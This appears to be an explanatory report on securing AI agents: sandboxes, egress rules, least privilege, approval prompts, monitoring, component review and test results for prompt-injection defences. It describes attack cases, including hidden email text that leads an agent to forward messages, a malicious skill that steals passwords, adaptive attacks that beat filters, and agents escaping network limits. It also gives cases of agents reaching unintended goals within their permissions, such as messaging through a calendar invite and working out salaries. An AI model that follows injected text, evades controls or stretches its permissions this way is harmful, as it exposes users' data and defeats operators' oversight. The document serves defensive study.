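# Runtime Controls and Lifecycle Security for AI Agents

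## The parts of an AI agent and the controls at each stage

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out on a user's behalf through software tools. For example, an agent with access to a calendar can move a meeting as well as answer questions about the schedule. The AI company Anthropic (2026) told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that the term has no settled definition, but its various uses share this combination of choosing and acting. A manipulated agent may delete files or send messages, not just give a bad answer as a chatbot would.

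Anthropic divides an agent into four parts. The model reads text and proposes the next step. The tools are programs the model can use, for instance to open a file or run a command. The harness is the software around the model that passes its requests to the tools, keeps the context and repeats the cycle until the task is done. The execution environment is where the tools run, including the files, passwords and network connections available there. Anthropic uses this division to argue that the harness and the environment, more than the model, determine how much harm a failure does.

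The cycle is vulnerable because the user's request and the contents of a web page both reach the model as text, and the model can't reliably tell instructions from information. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise reviews of a kettle, and one reviewer has written that any AI reading the page should answer in rhyme. If the agent writes its summary in rhyme, it has followed the reviewer's instruction as if it came from the user. This is called indirect prompt injection. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a more harmful case in which hidden text in a stranger's email leads an email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker.

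Agents can also do damage without any attacker. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and those from a particular person, meaning only the emails that fit both descriptions, and the agent deletes every email that fits either. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which describes an isolated environment for coding agents on Apple computers, treats the agent as the adversary, whatever the reason for its behaviour.

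### From design to operation

A runtime control acts while the agent is running, in a test or in real use. People apply an earlier-stage control before an agent or component runs, or before they accept an update to it. Lifecycle security means controls at every stage, including runtime. Writers divide the lifecycle into stages differently, but five stages are enough to cover the main controls.

The main task at the design stage is threat modelling. Designers list what they want to protect, what could harm it and by which route, and then choose a control for each route. Prasakis draws two boundaries. The first, between the agent and the computer it runs on, protects that computer's files and programs. The second, between the agent and the outside world, keeps data from leaking out and protects outsiders from the agent. Both boundaries matter because limiting file access does not stop the agent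 from sending out data it is allowed to read.

During development, builders train the model and assemble the software around it. In adversarial training, they expose the model to simulated attacks and adjust it to stay on the user's task more often, though this doesn't guarantee that it will resist the next attack. Builders also draw on a software supply chain, which now includes skills (installable packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that teach an agent a task) and MCP servers (programs that offer tools or data to agents through an open standard, the Model Context Protocol). A software bill of materials lists all these components and their versions. When someone finds a flaw in a component, builders can use the list to identify the agents that contain it, but the list doesn't block anything by itself. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a comparison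 of security frameworks, includes these lists in the development-phase requirements of the US Defense Department's AI office.

Testing includes red teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission and report which attacks succeeded. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has red-teamed the misuse safeguards on Anthropic's models. Developers can fix the flaws a red team finds, but finding none shows only that the attacks the team tried failed. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers, argues that no finite set of tests can rule out unsafe behaviour when an agent meets new inputs and new combinations of tools.

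Deployment covers release, installation and the granting of access. With code signing, a publisher computes a short fingerprint of a package and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the package is unchanged. The signature identifies the signer but does not show that the code is harmless. A provenance record adds the package's history, such as its source code and build process, so that a buyer can spot a package built from something other than the published source. Code signing is older than AI agents. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) describes organisations testing a software image, then signing it and sending it to a registry.

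During operation, people approve actions, watch for trouble, withdraw permissions and respond to incidents. Chen and colleagues separate this stage from deployment because someone may install a skill once and then run it for many sessions while its permissions change. Most controls apply at more than one stage. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* uses four stages, and 11 of its 15 families of controls recur at all four. Runtime monitoring appears only in the last two.

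### How the runtime controls work

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the user lists permitted folders and internet domains in advance, and the operating system applies those limits to every shell command and any process the command starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* says operating-system enforcement matters because a check inside the agent's own software can no longer track a command once it launches another program. Claude Code's shell sandbox is off by default, and the agent's file tools and local MCP servers run outside it.

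Egress control limits which outside addresses an agent may send data to. Usually a relay program checks each destination against a list of approved ones. The weakness is that an approved site may accept uploads from anyone, including an attacker with an account there. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* therefore concludes that approving a domain means approving every function available through it.

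Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. An agent that pays bills does not need to be able to pay arbitrary recipients. NVIDIA recommends starting an agent with no passwords or access keys and supplying short-lived ones for each task. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) points out that a sandbox is no substitute for least privilege, because an agent with too many permissions keeps all its keys inside the sandbox.

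An approval prompt pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses an action, so its value depends on how carefully that person reads it. Anthropic reports that users approved roughly 93% of prompts in Claude Code and paid less attention to each one as the number of prompts grew. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have deserved approval.

Monitoring means recording what the agent does and looking for signs of trouble. The harness is the natural place to do this because every action passes through it. A classifier, a model trained to recognise attacks, can inspect a tool's output before the agent reads it. A log can help later, but after a successful injection it may show only an ordinary, authorised request. Isolation can also make monitoring harder. When Anthropic put its office agent, Claude Cowork, inside a virtual machine, customers'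 security software could no longer monitor what the agent was doing.

The Frontier Model Forum also distinguishes deterministic controls from probabilistic ones. A firewall that blocks an address is deterministic because it does so whatever the model has read, while a classifier is probabilistic and misses some attacks. The distinction does not follow the order of the stages, since deterministic controls include both signature checks, which come early, and firewalls, which act at runtime as classifiers do.

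### Containers and virtual machines

The strength of a sandbox depends on what separates it from the host, the computer it runs on. A container packages an application with its own libraries but uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls programs' access to memory, files and devices. Code in the container makes requests directly to that kernel, so if the kernel has a flaw, hostile code can exploit it and take over the whole machine, including other containers. *Tracekit Box* (2026) gives this risk as a reason to run agents in virtual machines.

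A virtual machine has its own kernel. An attacker who breaks that kernel controls only the guest system and must still defeat the hypervisor, the software that separates guest from host. Virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly, though Firecracker, a stripped-down system for running them, starts one in a few hundred milliseconds. gVisor is a middle option that handles a program's requests with a separate kernel running as an ordinary application, so an attacker has to break both that kernel and the host's.

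The ranking has limits. Prasakis accepts that containers are weaker than small virtual machines, but leaves open how Apple's Seatbelt compares, because Seatbelt shares the host's kernel while enforcing a specific policy inside it. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a warning that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain an agent skilled at hacking. An intruder inside any sandbox, however strong, can use everything the sandbox is allowed to use.

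### When people make a control and when it acts

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) classifies sandboxing as a deployment control, while Chen and colleagues treat it as containment during execution. The two descriptions are compatible because an operator configures a sandbox before use and the operating system enforces it during use. Similarly, developers finish adversarial training before release, which makes it an earlier-stage control, but it takes effect when the model is attacked.

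| Control | When people prepare it | When it has an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Design | When designers choose controls from it |
| Adversarial training | Development | When the model reads an attack |
| Software bill of materials | Development | When someone looks up a newly found flaw |
| Red teaming | Testing | When developers fix what it found |
| Signature and provenance record | Release | When someone checks them at installation or update |
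| Least privilege | Design and deployment | At each use of a tool or password |
| Sandbox and egress control | Deployment | At each file access or connection |
| Approval prompt | Deployment | Before an action that needs consent |
| Monitoring | Deployment | During the run and in later investigation |

### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that prints dates in the wrong order. The project uses an unfamiliar testing program, and the agent proposes installing a third-party skill for it from a public registry. The skill's author has included a script that steals passwords.

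The first controls that could stop the theft apply before the skill runs. The registry's reviewers may reject the skill. A signature check would catch a copy altered in transit, but it passes this skill because the author signed the malicious version. A provenance record might reveal a mismatch with the published source. These are earlier-stage controls for the skill, even though the agent is already running. The approval prompt is a runtime control, and the developer who answers it may see little more than the skill's name and description.

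After installation, the skill's instructions enter the model's context, where adversarial training or a classifier may defeat any hidden orders. The skill's script runs as a program, so it can do harm without influencing the model. A sandbox around the whole agent confines the script, but one around shell commands alone may not, because NVIDIA reports that scripts in skills often run outside such sandboxes by default. The script can't steal passwords that the operator never put in the environment, and if some are there, egress control can block the connection that would send them out.

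The agent then reads the bug report, edits a file and runs the tests. The report could also contain an injection. To edit the file, the agent needs permission to write in the project folder, which would also let a compromised agent add a flaw to the code. Anthropic's documentation warns that isolation does not prevent this. The project's tests and a colleague's review might catch the flaw. NVIDIA would forbid the agent from writing to its own configuration files, even within the project, because commands placed there can later run outside the sandbox.

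After the fix, logs may help investigators work out what the skill did, and the bill of materials shows which other agents include it. The operator can withdraw the skill's access and delete the sandbox and anything left in it. If the author publishes a new version, someone has to repeat the installation checks. A tool hosted on a remote server may have no new version to inspect, because the server's operator can change the tool's behaviour at any time after approval.

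### What is in dispute

Hardly anyone rejects either runtime controls or lifecycle security. Anthropic stresses the execution environment but also reviews the third-party services in its directory. Chen and colleagues call for security across the lifecycle and count isolation during execution among the decisive controls. The disagreement is over how much each can be relied on, and that question can be interpreted in three ways.

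It may mean which controls prevent compromise by keeping an attacker or a faulty component from gaining influence over the agent. Reviews, provenance checks and adversarial training directly address this. A sandbox often does not. In the example, the malicious skill still runs inside it.

It may instead mean which controls limit the damage after a compromise. Here sandboxes, egress control and least privilege matter most, although some of their value comes from earlier decisions, such as keeping passwords away from the agent.

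Or it may mean where effort should go next. Anthropic's engineers split risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. If *p* is the probability of a compromise and *D* is the average damage from one, the expected loss is *p* × *D*, and cutting either factor by a tenth cuts the loss by a tenth. Effort should then go wherever it reduces a factor by the larger proportion, which may differ greatly between a team with no sandbox and one that already has a good one. The two factors are not independent, since a malicious component that rewrites the agent's configuration can both start a compromise and weaken the sandbox meant to contain it.

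In a literature search ending in March 2026, Chen and colleagues found that 11 of 12 defence systems controlled the use of tools, while only one addressed supply-chain provenance. Provenance has therefore received little research. Whether more work on it would prevent the most harm depends on how often compromises arrive through components and how often sandboxes contain them.

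## The arguments for each side

In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted more than 80 substantive comments that NIST received in March 2026 on how to secure AI agents. In its comment, Anthropic makes the main argument for relying on runtime controls and gives two clear examples of harm that those controls may miss. Anthropic has a commercial interest, since it sells models and agents and asks NIST to favour measurement over technical mandates, but that does not affect whether its premises are true.

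### No model resists every hostile input

Anthropic argues that some attacks will take over the agent, because no model will ever resist every hostile input, and that the harm then depends on what the agent can reach. A hijacked model with wide file access and a store of passwords can do far more damage than the same model in a tight sandbox with few tools. Anthropic concludes that it is more useful to ask how much damage a compromise would do than whether someone can compromise the model.

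*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why the first premise may be true. In it, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection. Tests so far are consistent with this view. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a comment from the think tank CNAS, cites adaptive attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time against 12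 defences with near-zero reported failure rates.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, proposes treating the model as untrusted, the way an operating system treats the programs it runs. A separate component called a reference monitor checks each action the model requests against a written policy and blocks any action the policy forbids. If the monitor works and the agent cannot bypass it, forbidden actions fail whether an attacker has fooled the model or training has given it bad goals.

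A model's own resistance to attack reduces the expected loss by making takeovers less frequent. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. A deterministic rule, such as a blocked address, works on every attempt.

Anthropic itself proposes combining controls on the environment with other kinds. It argues that different kinds of control catch different failures, so adding more of one kind is not enough to make a system resilient. Its defence against prompt injection combines training, permission prompts and classifiers that inspect the model's inputs, outputs and internal activity. Anthropic also accepts that tight limits make an agent less useful. An agent built for one workflow can have a few narrow tools, but one meant for any task a user brings needs wide access and so has to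 depend more on other controls.

### Agents choose their actions as they run

Developers can read and test the rules a conventional program follows, but an agent picks its next step based on what it has just seen. Like Chen and colleagues, Hayum and colleagues conclude that nobody can test an agent exhaustively. Even ignoring the details of each request, an agent that has ten tools and takes 20 steps could use the tools in 10<sup>20</sup> different orders. A laboratory testing a million orders a second would need about three million years to try them all. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that an agent may also take different actions when given the same request again, so a property that testers verified on one run may not hold on the next.

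A runtime control avoids some of this problem because it applies to the action the agent is about to take. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, give the example of a list of permitted tools, which works the same way whether or not the model's training included anything like the current situation. Many sequences of steps also end in the same few dangerous actions. A rule that every payment needs approval covers every sequence that ends in a payment, including those no tester imagined.

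However, someone still has to decide the rules. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs at installation. An agent receives its job in conversation, and the job can change halfway through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that instructions such as "do not share sensitive data" cannot be translated exactly into permissions, because what counts as sensitive depends on the context. Asking another language model to write the policy would bring back the unpredictability the policy was meant to remove.

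Rules about single actions can also miss harm that builds up over many actions. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Lotfi and Karim (2026) describe a clinical agent that speeds up several hospital discharges. Each decision is well justified, but together they break a rule on how long patients should remain under observation. A check that takes earlier actions into account might catch this, but it would need the hospital's rule in a form that software can apply. Lotfi and Karim found no existing method that reliably derives such checks from written standards. Unpredictability is therefore a reason not to rely entirely on testing, but it also makes good runtime rules hard to write.

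### Operators can limit a model they cannot retrain

Many companies build agents on a model that another company trained. They can't retrain it, but they can decide which files it reads, which tools it uses and when it must ask permission. Hayum and colleagues argue that these decisions greatly affect the risk. One company may let the model read only messages from trusted staff, while another lets the same model read emails from strangers.

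Changing a limit also has more predictable effects than changing a model. After retraining a model, developers struggle to confirm that a weakness is gone or that the fix works in other settings. By contrast, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that an operator who narrows the set of permitted actions keeps every earlier prohibition, as long as enforcement still works. For example, removing an agent's permission to delete files can't give it permission to send them.

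This is a good reason for an operator to prefer runtime limits to retraining, but a weaker reason to prefer them to other earlier-stage controls. An operator can choose a different model, refuse a skill, insist on a fixed version of a tool or test the assembled agent without retraining anything. Hayum and colleagues want AI developers to supply safe settings by default, arguing that security which depends on manual effort will fail for most users because they won't make the effort. Safe defaults would move much of the work back to design.

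Ng and colleagues make the strongest general case for runtime controls. They collected 52 publicly reported incidents involving agents and language models between March 2016 and January 2026, and judged that a working layer of runtime controls could have prevented 40 of them and reduced the harm in 11. They attributed the remaining incident, which involved Meta's game-playing system CICERO, mainly to the system's internal goals.

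The survey gives less support for runtime controls over earlier ones than its figure of 40 might suggest. The researchers relied on their own judgement, in hindsight, of what a control could have done. They did not assess how many of the same incidents better testing or component review would have prevented, so those earlier controls might also score well. Some incidents involved chatbots, such as Microsoft's Tay, that had far less access to tools than an agent has. A layer also has to be configured correctly to count as "working".

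Ng and colleagues argued mainly against relying on model training. They estimated from paper titles that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 8 to 12 times as many papers on alignment during training as on controls at deployment. Chen and colleagues found much more work on controlling tool use than on provenance. Both findings can be true because Ng and colleagues compared runtime controls with training, while Chen and colleagues compared them with supply-chain checks.

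The "contract" that Ng and colleagues propose also covers claims of success. The harness would accept a task as finished only after finding evidence independent of the model's own report, such as a fresh run of a project's tests after a coding agent reports fixing a bug. The researchers acknowledge that a bad test would still let bad work through. When the evidence is a test, the runtime control depends on how well people wrote that test during development.

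### What access limits leave over

The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, adds an argument specifically for runtime oversight in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). An agent with valid credentials and properly granted permissions may still drift from the purpose they were granted for, and a check of permissions alone will let it continue. The foundation concludes that access control and confinement leave a risk that only runtime controls can address.

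The foundation divides runtime controls into sandboxing, which limits what an agent can do, and oversight, which involves monitoring the agent within those limits and intervening when something goes wrong. It wants NIST to treat oversight as a separate technical layer and to standardise reports of incidents and near misses, including attacks that a control blocked. It also wants research on how to measure how far an agent has strayed from its task, and on "risk budgets" that cap total exposure over a long run.

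Drift is hard to recognise. A monitor needs some description of the agent's intended purpose, and Anthropic warns that whether an unexpected route is resourceful or unwanted often depends on context the agent lacks. The monitor may lack it too. Poisoned memory makes detection harder still. An agent may save a misleading statement from a document and act on it weeks after a scanner has cleared the document. The action then looks like ordinary reasoning from facts the agent already treats as reliable.

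Risk budgets avoid part of this difficulty because they don't require judging intentions. For example, an operator could stop an agent after it has sent 20 emails in an hour, whatever the reason. That would limit a leak, but it would also interrupt an agent with 30 legitimate messages to send.

The foundation's claim that *only* runtime controls can address the remaining risk seems too strong. An operator who discovers that an agent misuses a permission can redesign the agent to work without it. The foundation also doesn't rely on runtime oversight alone. Its other main proposal concerns an earlier decision about who should have access to the most powerful AI capabilities for cyberattack and defence.

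### People can build the boundary wrong

The argument for earlier-stage controls begins with the work of designing a boundary. Someone has to choose what it protects, write the policy, build the software that enforces it and find every route around it. A mistake in any of these steps can leave the agent with access it should not have, even if every component then runs as intended.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists three ways people weaken a boundary. Users may misunderstand a permission prompt, administrators may write too generous a policy, and developers may leave a bug in the software that checks requests. One of its examples is Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out. The approval mechanism worked as built, but its developers had mistakenly exempted a network command that could also send data to an outside server. Researchers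 showed that hidden instructions in a code file could use this exemption to leak passwords.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) specifies a system that checks agents' actions before they run. It states that its guarantees depend on the checking system, its policies and the underlying computers being trustworthy, and that an attacker who compromises the checking system defeats every guarantee. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues that runtime filtering usually can't make an agent safe if its designers gave it broad tools and a poorly defined job. Some controls have to come from the architecture, such as leaving out a tool.

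Supporters of runtime controls can answer that every security measure involves design, and that it is better to have to get a boundary right than a model, because people can read a boundary's rules, compare its software with a specification and correct any errors they find. This works best when the enforcing software is small and does one job, and less well when containment depends on large shared services. OpenAI discovered this when agents escaped network restrictions through a service for downloading software packages.

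The argument therefore supports designing and testing the boundary carefully. It doesn't by itself show that operators should spend heavily on reviewing third-party skills, because even a perfect review of every skill would not have changed Claude Code's list.

### A compromised component arrives with trust already granted

The argument for reviewing components is that an approved tool can run code, and its output goes directly into the text the model uses to decide what to do next. Anthropic describes a compromised tool as a risk of both malicious code and prompt injection, and notes that traditional supply-chain frameworks cover only the code. An attacker who controls a tool the user has already approved does not need to get past the approval process.

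Runtime checks may have little evidence that a tool is malicious. Suppose an agent sends a contract to a translation tool, which returns a good translation but keeps a copy of the contract for the tool's author. A runtime system would detect only an approved tool receiving a document it was supposed to receive. *AARM* treats tools as only partly trusted for this reason. It can restrict which tools an agent calls and what the agent sends them, but it can't prevent malicious behaviour inside a tool. Reviewing the tool's code or checking who publishes it could reveal the problem before the tool receives any contracts.

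When one agent passes information to another, the second may also trust it more than it would have trusted the original source, such as a hostile web page. Anthropic compares this to a software supply chain that carries an agent's state instead of code. No established method verifies what passes along it. But separate agents can also help, because a system can assign one agent to read untrusted material and keep that agent away from anything valuable.

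Early review gives less protection against remote tools, which can change after approval. Lotfi and Karim report that many client programs never recheck a tool's description, so an attacker can replace a harmless description with a malicious one after approval. They call for continuous checks, but even those may miss a change in how the remote server handles data if the description stays the same. Fixing the version of a locally installed tool helps much more, because the user's copy then changes only with an update.

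Reviewers also can't foresee every use. A skill for searching files may be harmless in an agent with no network access but dangerous in one that can send email. Anthropic nevertheless calls curation by trusted parties the main defence against compromised tools today. It advises users to try tools from outside its reviewed directory in a sandbox before giving them real data. This uses a runtime control, the sandbox, for testing at an earlier stage of the lifecycle, but a tool could behave well during the trial and change afterwards.

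### Harm within granted permissions

A sandbox blocks access that an agent should not have, but it can't distinguish good uses of permitted access from bad ones. Anthropic gives two examples with no attacker. In the first, an agent without access to email uses its permission to edit the calendar to send a message in the description of a meeting invitation. In the second, an agent barred from the personnel system works out employees' salaries by combining budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage, all of which it has permission to read.

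In both cases the agent pursues the user's goal by a route the user never meant to allow. Blocking the calendar would prevent the first case, but it would also stop the agent from arranging meetings. Stricter control of the personnel system would not prevent the second, because the agent never accesses that system. The company would have to move the offer letters, give the agent a narrower set of documents, or forbid it to combine certain kinds of information. The company can take the first two measures before the agent starts work, but the third is a runtime rule that somebody must think of in advance.

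Anthropic points out that such cases also fall outside NIST's guidance on computer security incidents, which defines an incident partly as something that happens "without lawful authority". All seven examples in the guidance begin with an attacker. A security team that follows the guidance closely might not record the salary case as an incident. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Microsoft raised the same problem.

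#### The confused deputy

An attacker can also cause harm through an agent's permissions, a problem computer scientists have studied since long before language models. In a 1988 article, Norm Hardy named it the "confused deputy". The deputy is a program that has more authority than the person asking it for help and mistakenly uses that authority on the person's behalf. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) cites Hardy's article and examines the same kind of failure in agent software.

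*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells Hardy's example of a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory, which also held a billing file. A user asked the compiler to write its debugging output to a file and gave the name of the billing file. Using its own permission, the compiler overwrote the bills, which the user could not have done directly.

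*Proof-of-Continuity* defines this formally. Let *U* be the user, *D* the deputy, *o* an object such as a file and *r* a right such as writing to it. A confused deputy occurs when *U* lacks the right *r* over *o*, *D* has it, *U* sends *D* a request, and *D* exercises the right as a result. This can happen without *D* breaking its own access rules, so a sandbox that enforces only *D*'s permissions would have allowed the compiler to overwrite the bills.

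Two examples involving salaries help show where the definition of a confused deputy applies. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who is not allowed to read the personnel database but asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent, which has access for administrative work, answers. It is a confused deputy, and a check on the employee's own permissions would have stopped it. In Anthropic's example, the agent has no access to the personnel database and instead combines documents it is allowed to read, so the same check on the database would not detect a problem.

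With agents, the person making the request may not be a user of the system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent hands the payment request to a finance agent but doesn't pass on the restriction that the job was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The service behind the tool can verify which agent called it, but can't verify whether the request came from the user or from an email.

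The compiler's makers could have fixed it fairly simply by having it open the named file with the user's permissions instead of its own. An agent is harder to fix because the hostile request arrives as ordinary content, a probabilistic model decides whether to follow it, and the authority may pass through several people, agents and services. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that designers should plan for the risk that remains. He favours limits that don't depend on a model, and recommends that while a model is processing information from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an agent couldn't make payments while reading a stranger's email.

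David C's rule would stop an agent from paying invoices that arrive by email, which some people want agents to do. A person could approve each payment, but they would catch a fraudulent invoice only if they checked it.

#### Rules about where information goes

Runtime controls can do more than grant or refuse access. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where labelled data may go. An agent might be allowed to read a location record but not to send it outside the company unless another program had removed personally identifying details. In the salary case, a company could label budget documents and offer letters and restrict any answer that combined them.

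The labels are hard to maintain because a language model mixes everything it reads, so the safe assumption at present is that each output carries the labels of every input. After a long task, almost everything carries almost every label, and the system must either block useful work or allow too many exceptions. Researchers are looking for ways to measure how much each input influenced an output but have not settled on a solution.

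Anthropic also trains its models to notice some of these problems. Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of its turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice its rate on the simplest ones. Asking might prevent the mistaken email deletion described in the previous section. It is less likely to help when the model sees no ambiguity, and Anthropic accepts that whether an action has serious consequences often depends on facts the model doesn't have. The harm an agent can do within its permissions is therefore the strongest argument for the earlier stages, at least where the remedy is to give the agent less access or to separate its tasks. It is a weaker argument for code signing or component review, because neither would have stopped the calendar message.

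### Testing can find a failure before it does harm

If an agent misunderstands an instruction and empties a test mailbox, its developers lose a few minutes, but the same mistake in a real mailbox may be permanent. The argument for testing assumes only that some failures show up in advance and that fixing them then is easier than dealing with the harm later. In a filing, Anthropic reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several Claude releases before launch and also attacked the misuse safeguards, and that this work materially improved what the company shipped. The filing doesn't list the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much harm the tests prevented.

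Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026), in *CRA and CCC's Response to the Notice of Request for Information*, think that developers too rarely test whole systems from end to end. They wrote for the Computing Research Association, which represents more than 270 North American research organisations, and its Computing Community Consortium. Agents, they say, may combine many tools and layers of software from different suppliers, which gives attackers more chances to poison the code. They also cite an earlier consortium paper that criticised the habit of securing systems after design or even deployment, when defenders are already trying to catch up. They want NIST to look for ways to reward companies that build security in from the start.

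The same comment gives reasons to doubt how much testing can achieve. Greenstadt and colleagues describe agents as extremely difficult to debug because their ability to adapt makes them less predictable. Fuzzing, a common way to test conventional software by feeding it large numbers of strange inputs, is harder to do and to interpret with agents because they can respond in so many ways. Some flaws may appear only under conditions that nobody thought to try. Anthropic adds that existing benchmarks tend to test models alone, against artificial attacks, in environments unlike those where people use agents.

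Testing the boundary is easier than testing the agent. Testers can definitively check whether a sandbox blocks a forbidden address without predicting why an agent might try to connect. They can also look for missing rules, such as the exemption in Claude Code. These tests make the runtime controls more reliable, even if nobody can test an agent's behaviour exhaustively.

A cautious release can reveal some of what testing misses, though it carries some risk of real harm. Anthropic first offered its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, to about 1,000 subscribers, and used what it learned to build safeguards before opening it to all paying users. Such a trial also depends on runtime controls, because whoever runs it needs good monitoring and a way to stop the agent.

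### An illustration with invented numbers

The arguments so far don't settle where the next effort should go, but a calculation with invented numbers can show what the choice depends on. Suppose an organisation faces 1,000 attacks on its agents in a year, of which 980 are ordinary attacks, such as hostile instructions in web pages. If 5% of these take over the agent, and 10% of those takeovers get past the runtime limits, the expected number of harms from ordinary attacks is 980 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 4.9 a year.

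The other 20 attacks arrive through a component the organisation trusts. They always take over the agent, and they get past the limits 80% of the time because the component already has much of the access it needs. These attacks are only 2% of the total, but they cause 20 × 1 × 0.80 = 16 of the 20.9 expected harms, or about 77%.

The organisation could review components more carefully and halve the number of attacks that arrive through them. Or it could tighten the runtime limits around components so that those attacks succeed 10% of the time, the same rate as other attacks.

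| Change | Harms from ordinary attacks | Harms through components | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4.9 | 16 | 20.9 |
| Halve the component attacks from 20 to 10 | 4.9 | 8 | 12.9 |
| Cut their success rate from 80% to 10% | 4.9 | 2 | 6.9 |
| Do both | 4.9 | 1 | 5.9 |

On these numbers, tighter runtime limits prevent 14 harms and better review prevents 8, even though most of the harm comes through the supply chain. The limits don't have to reduce the attack success rate to 10% to prevent more harms than review does, because any rate below 40% is enough.

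That comparison assumes the organisation can make both changes. Suppose 12 of the 16 harms depend on access the component needs for its job, as when the translation tool receives a confidential contract. Tighter limits could then stop only the other 4 without making the component useless. The success rate would fall to 60%, and review would prevent twice as many harms as the tighter limits.

Review might be limited in a similar way. If 10 of the 20 attacks come from remote tools that were harmless when the organisation approved them, an initial review can stop only the other 10, and it would have to catch all of those to halve the total. A review that caught 6 would prevent 4.8 harms, and the organisation would need repeated checks or runtime controls for the rest.

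Cost can also reverse the ranking of the two options. Suppose review halves the component attacks for $80,000, and tighter runtime limits cut the attacks' success rate to 10% for $210,000. Review then costs $10,000 for each harm it prevents and tighter limits cost $15,000, so review is better value even though it prevents fewer harms. Tighter limits would be cheaper per harm prevented only if they cost less than 1.75 times as much as review.

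The value of each change also depends on what the organisation has already done. After the review, tighter limits would prevent only 7 more harms, at $30,000 each. If the organisation tightened the limits first, the $80,000 review would prevent only one more harm.

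## Controlled tests of defences

The calculation above used assumed rates, but researchers have measured some of them, including how often hostile text takes over an agent and how often a scanner catches a malicious skill. The results depend on the attacker. In a static test, researchers replay a fixed collection of known attacks. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works, as a determined criminal would.

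### Defences in and around the model

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how far the two kinds of test can differ. It is the source of the 90% figure that Hayum and colleagues cited to NIST. Some of the attacks on the 12 defences came from software that proposed an attack, scored the result and tried again, and others came from an online competition with more than 500 participants.

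Two of the defences add wording to the prompt to keep the model on the user's task. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while reading hostile content, known attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks also raised the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, from 2% to 96% on the same benchmark.

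Four more defences were classifiers used as filters. The automated attacks beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. MELON, which runs the agent a second time to check whether a tool's output is steering it, failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it and 95% of the time against one who knew its design. On a subset of cases that were attacked both by people and automatically, the automated attacks succeeded in 69% of cases, and the people collectively succeeded in all of them.

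An ordinary hostile email is less dangerous than these percentages suggest, because the attackers in the tests had large computing budgets and some could see a filter's confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, but they found that combining several did not stop the adaptive attacks.

The results do little to settle whether runtime controls deserve more weight than controls applied earlier in the lifecycle, because adversarial training and runtime filters both failed. All 12 defences depend on a model responding correctly to text an attacker wrote. None was a sandbox, an egress rule or a limit on permissions, so the study is evidence against relying on probabilistic controls at any stage.

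### A competition against 13 models

The red-teaming company Gray Swan ran a larger test of the models themselves with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered coding, operating a computer through its screen and mouse, and using tools for work in fields such as finance and healthcare. An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

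Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were slightly harder to hijack, but with only 13 models the correlation could easily be due to chance.

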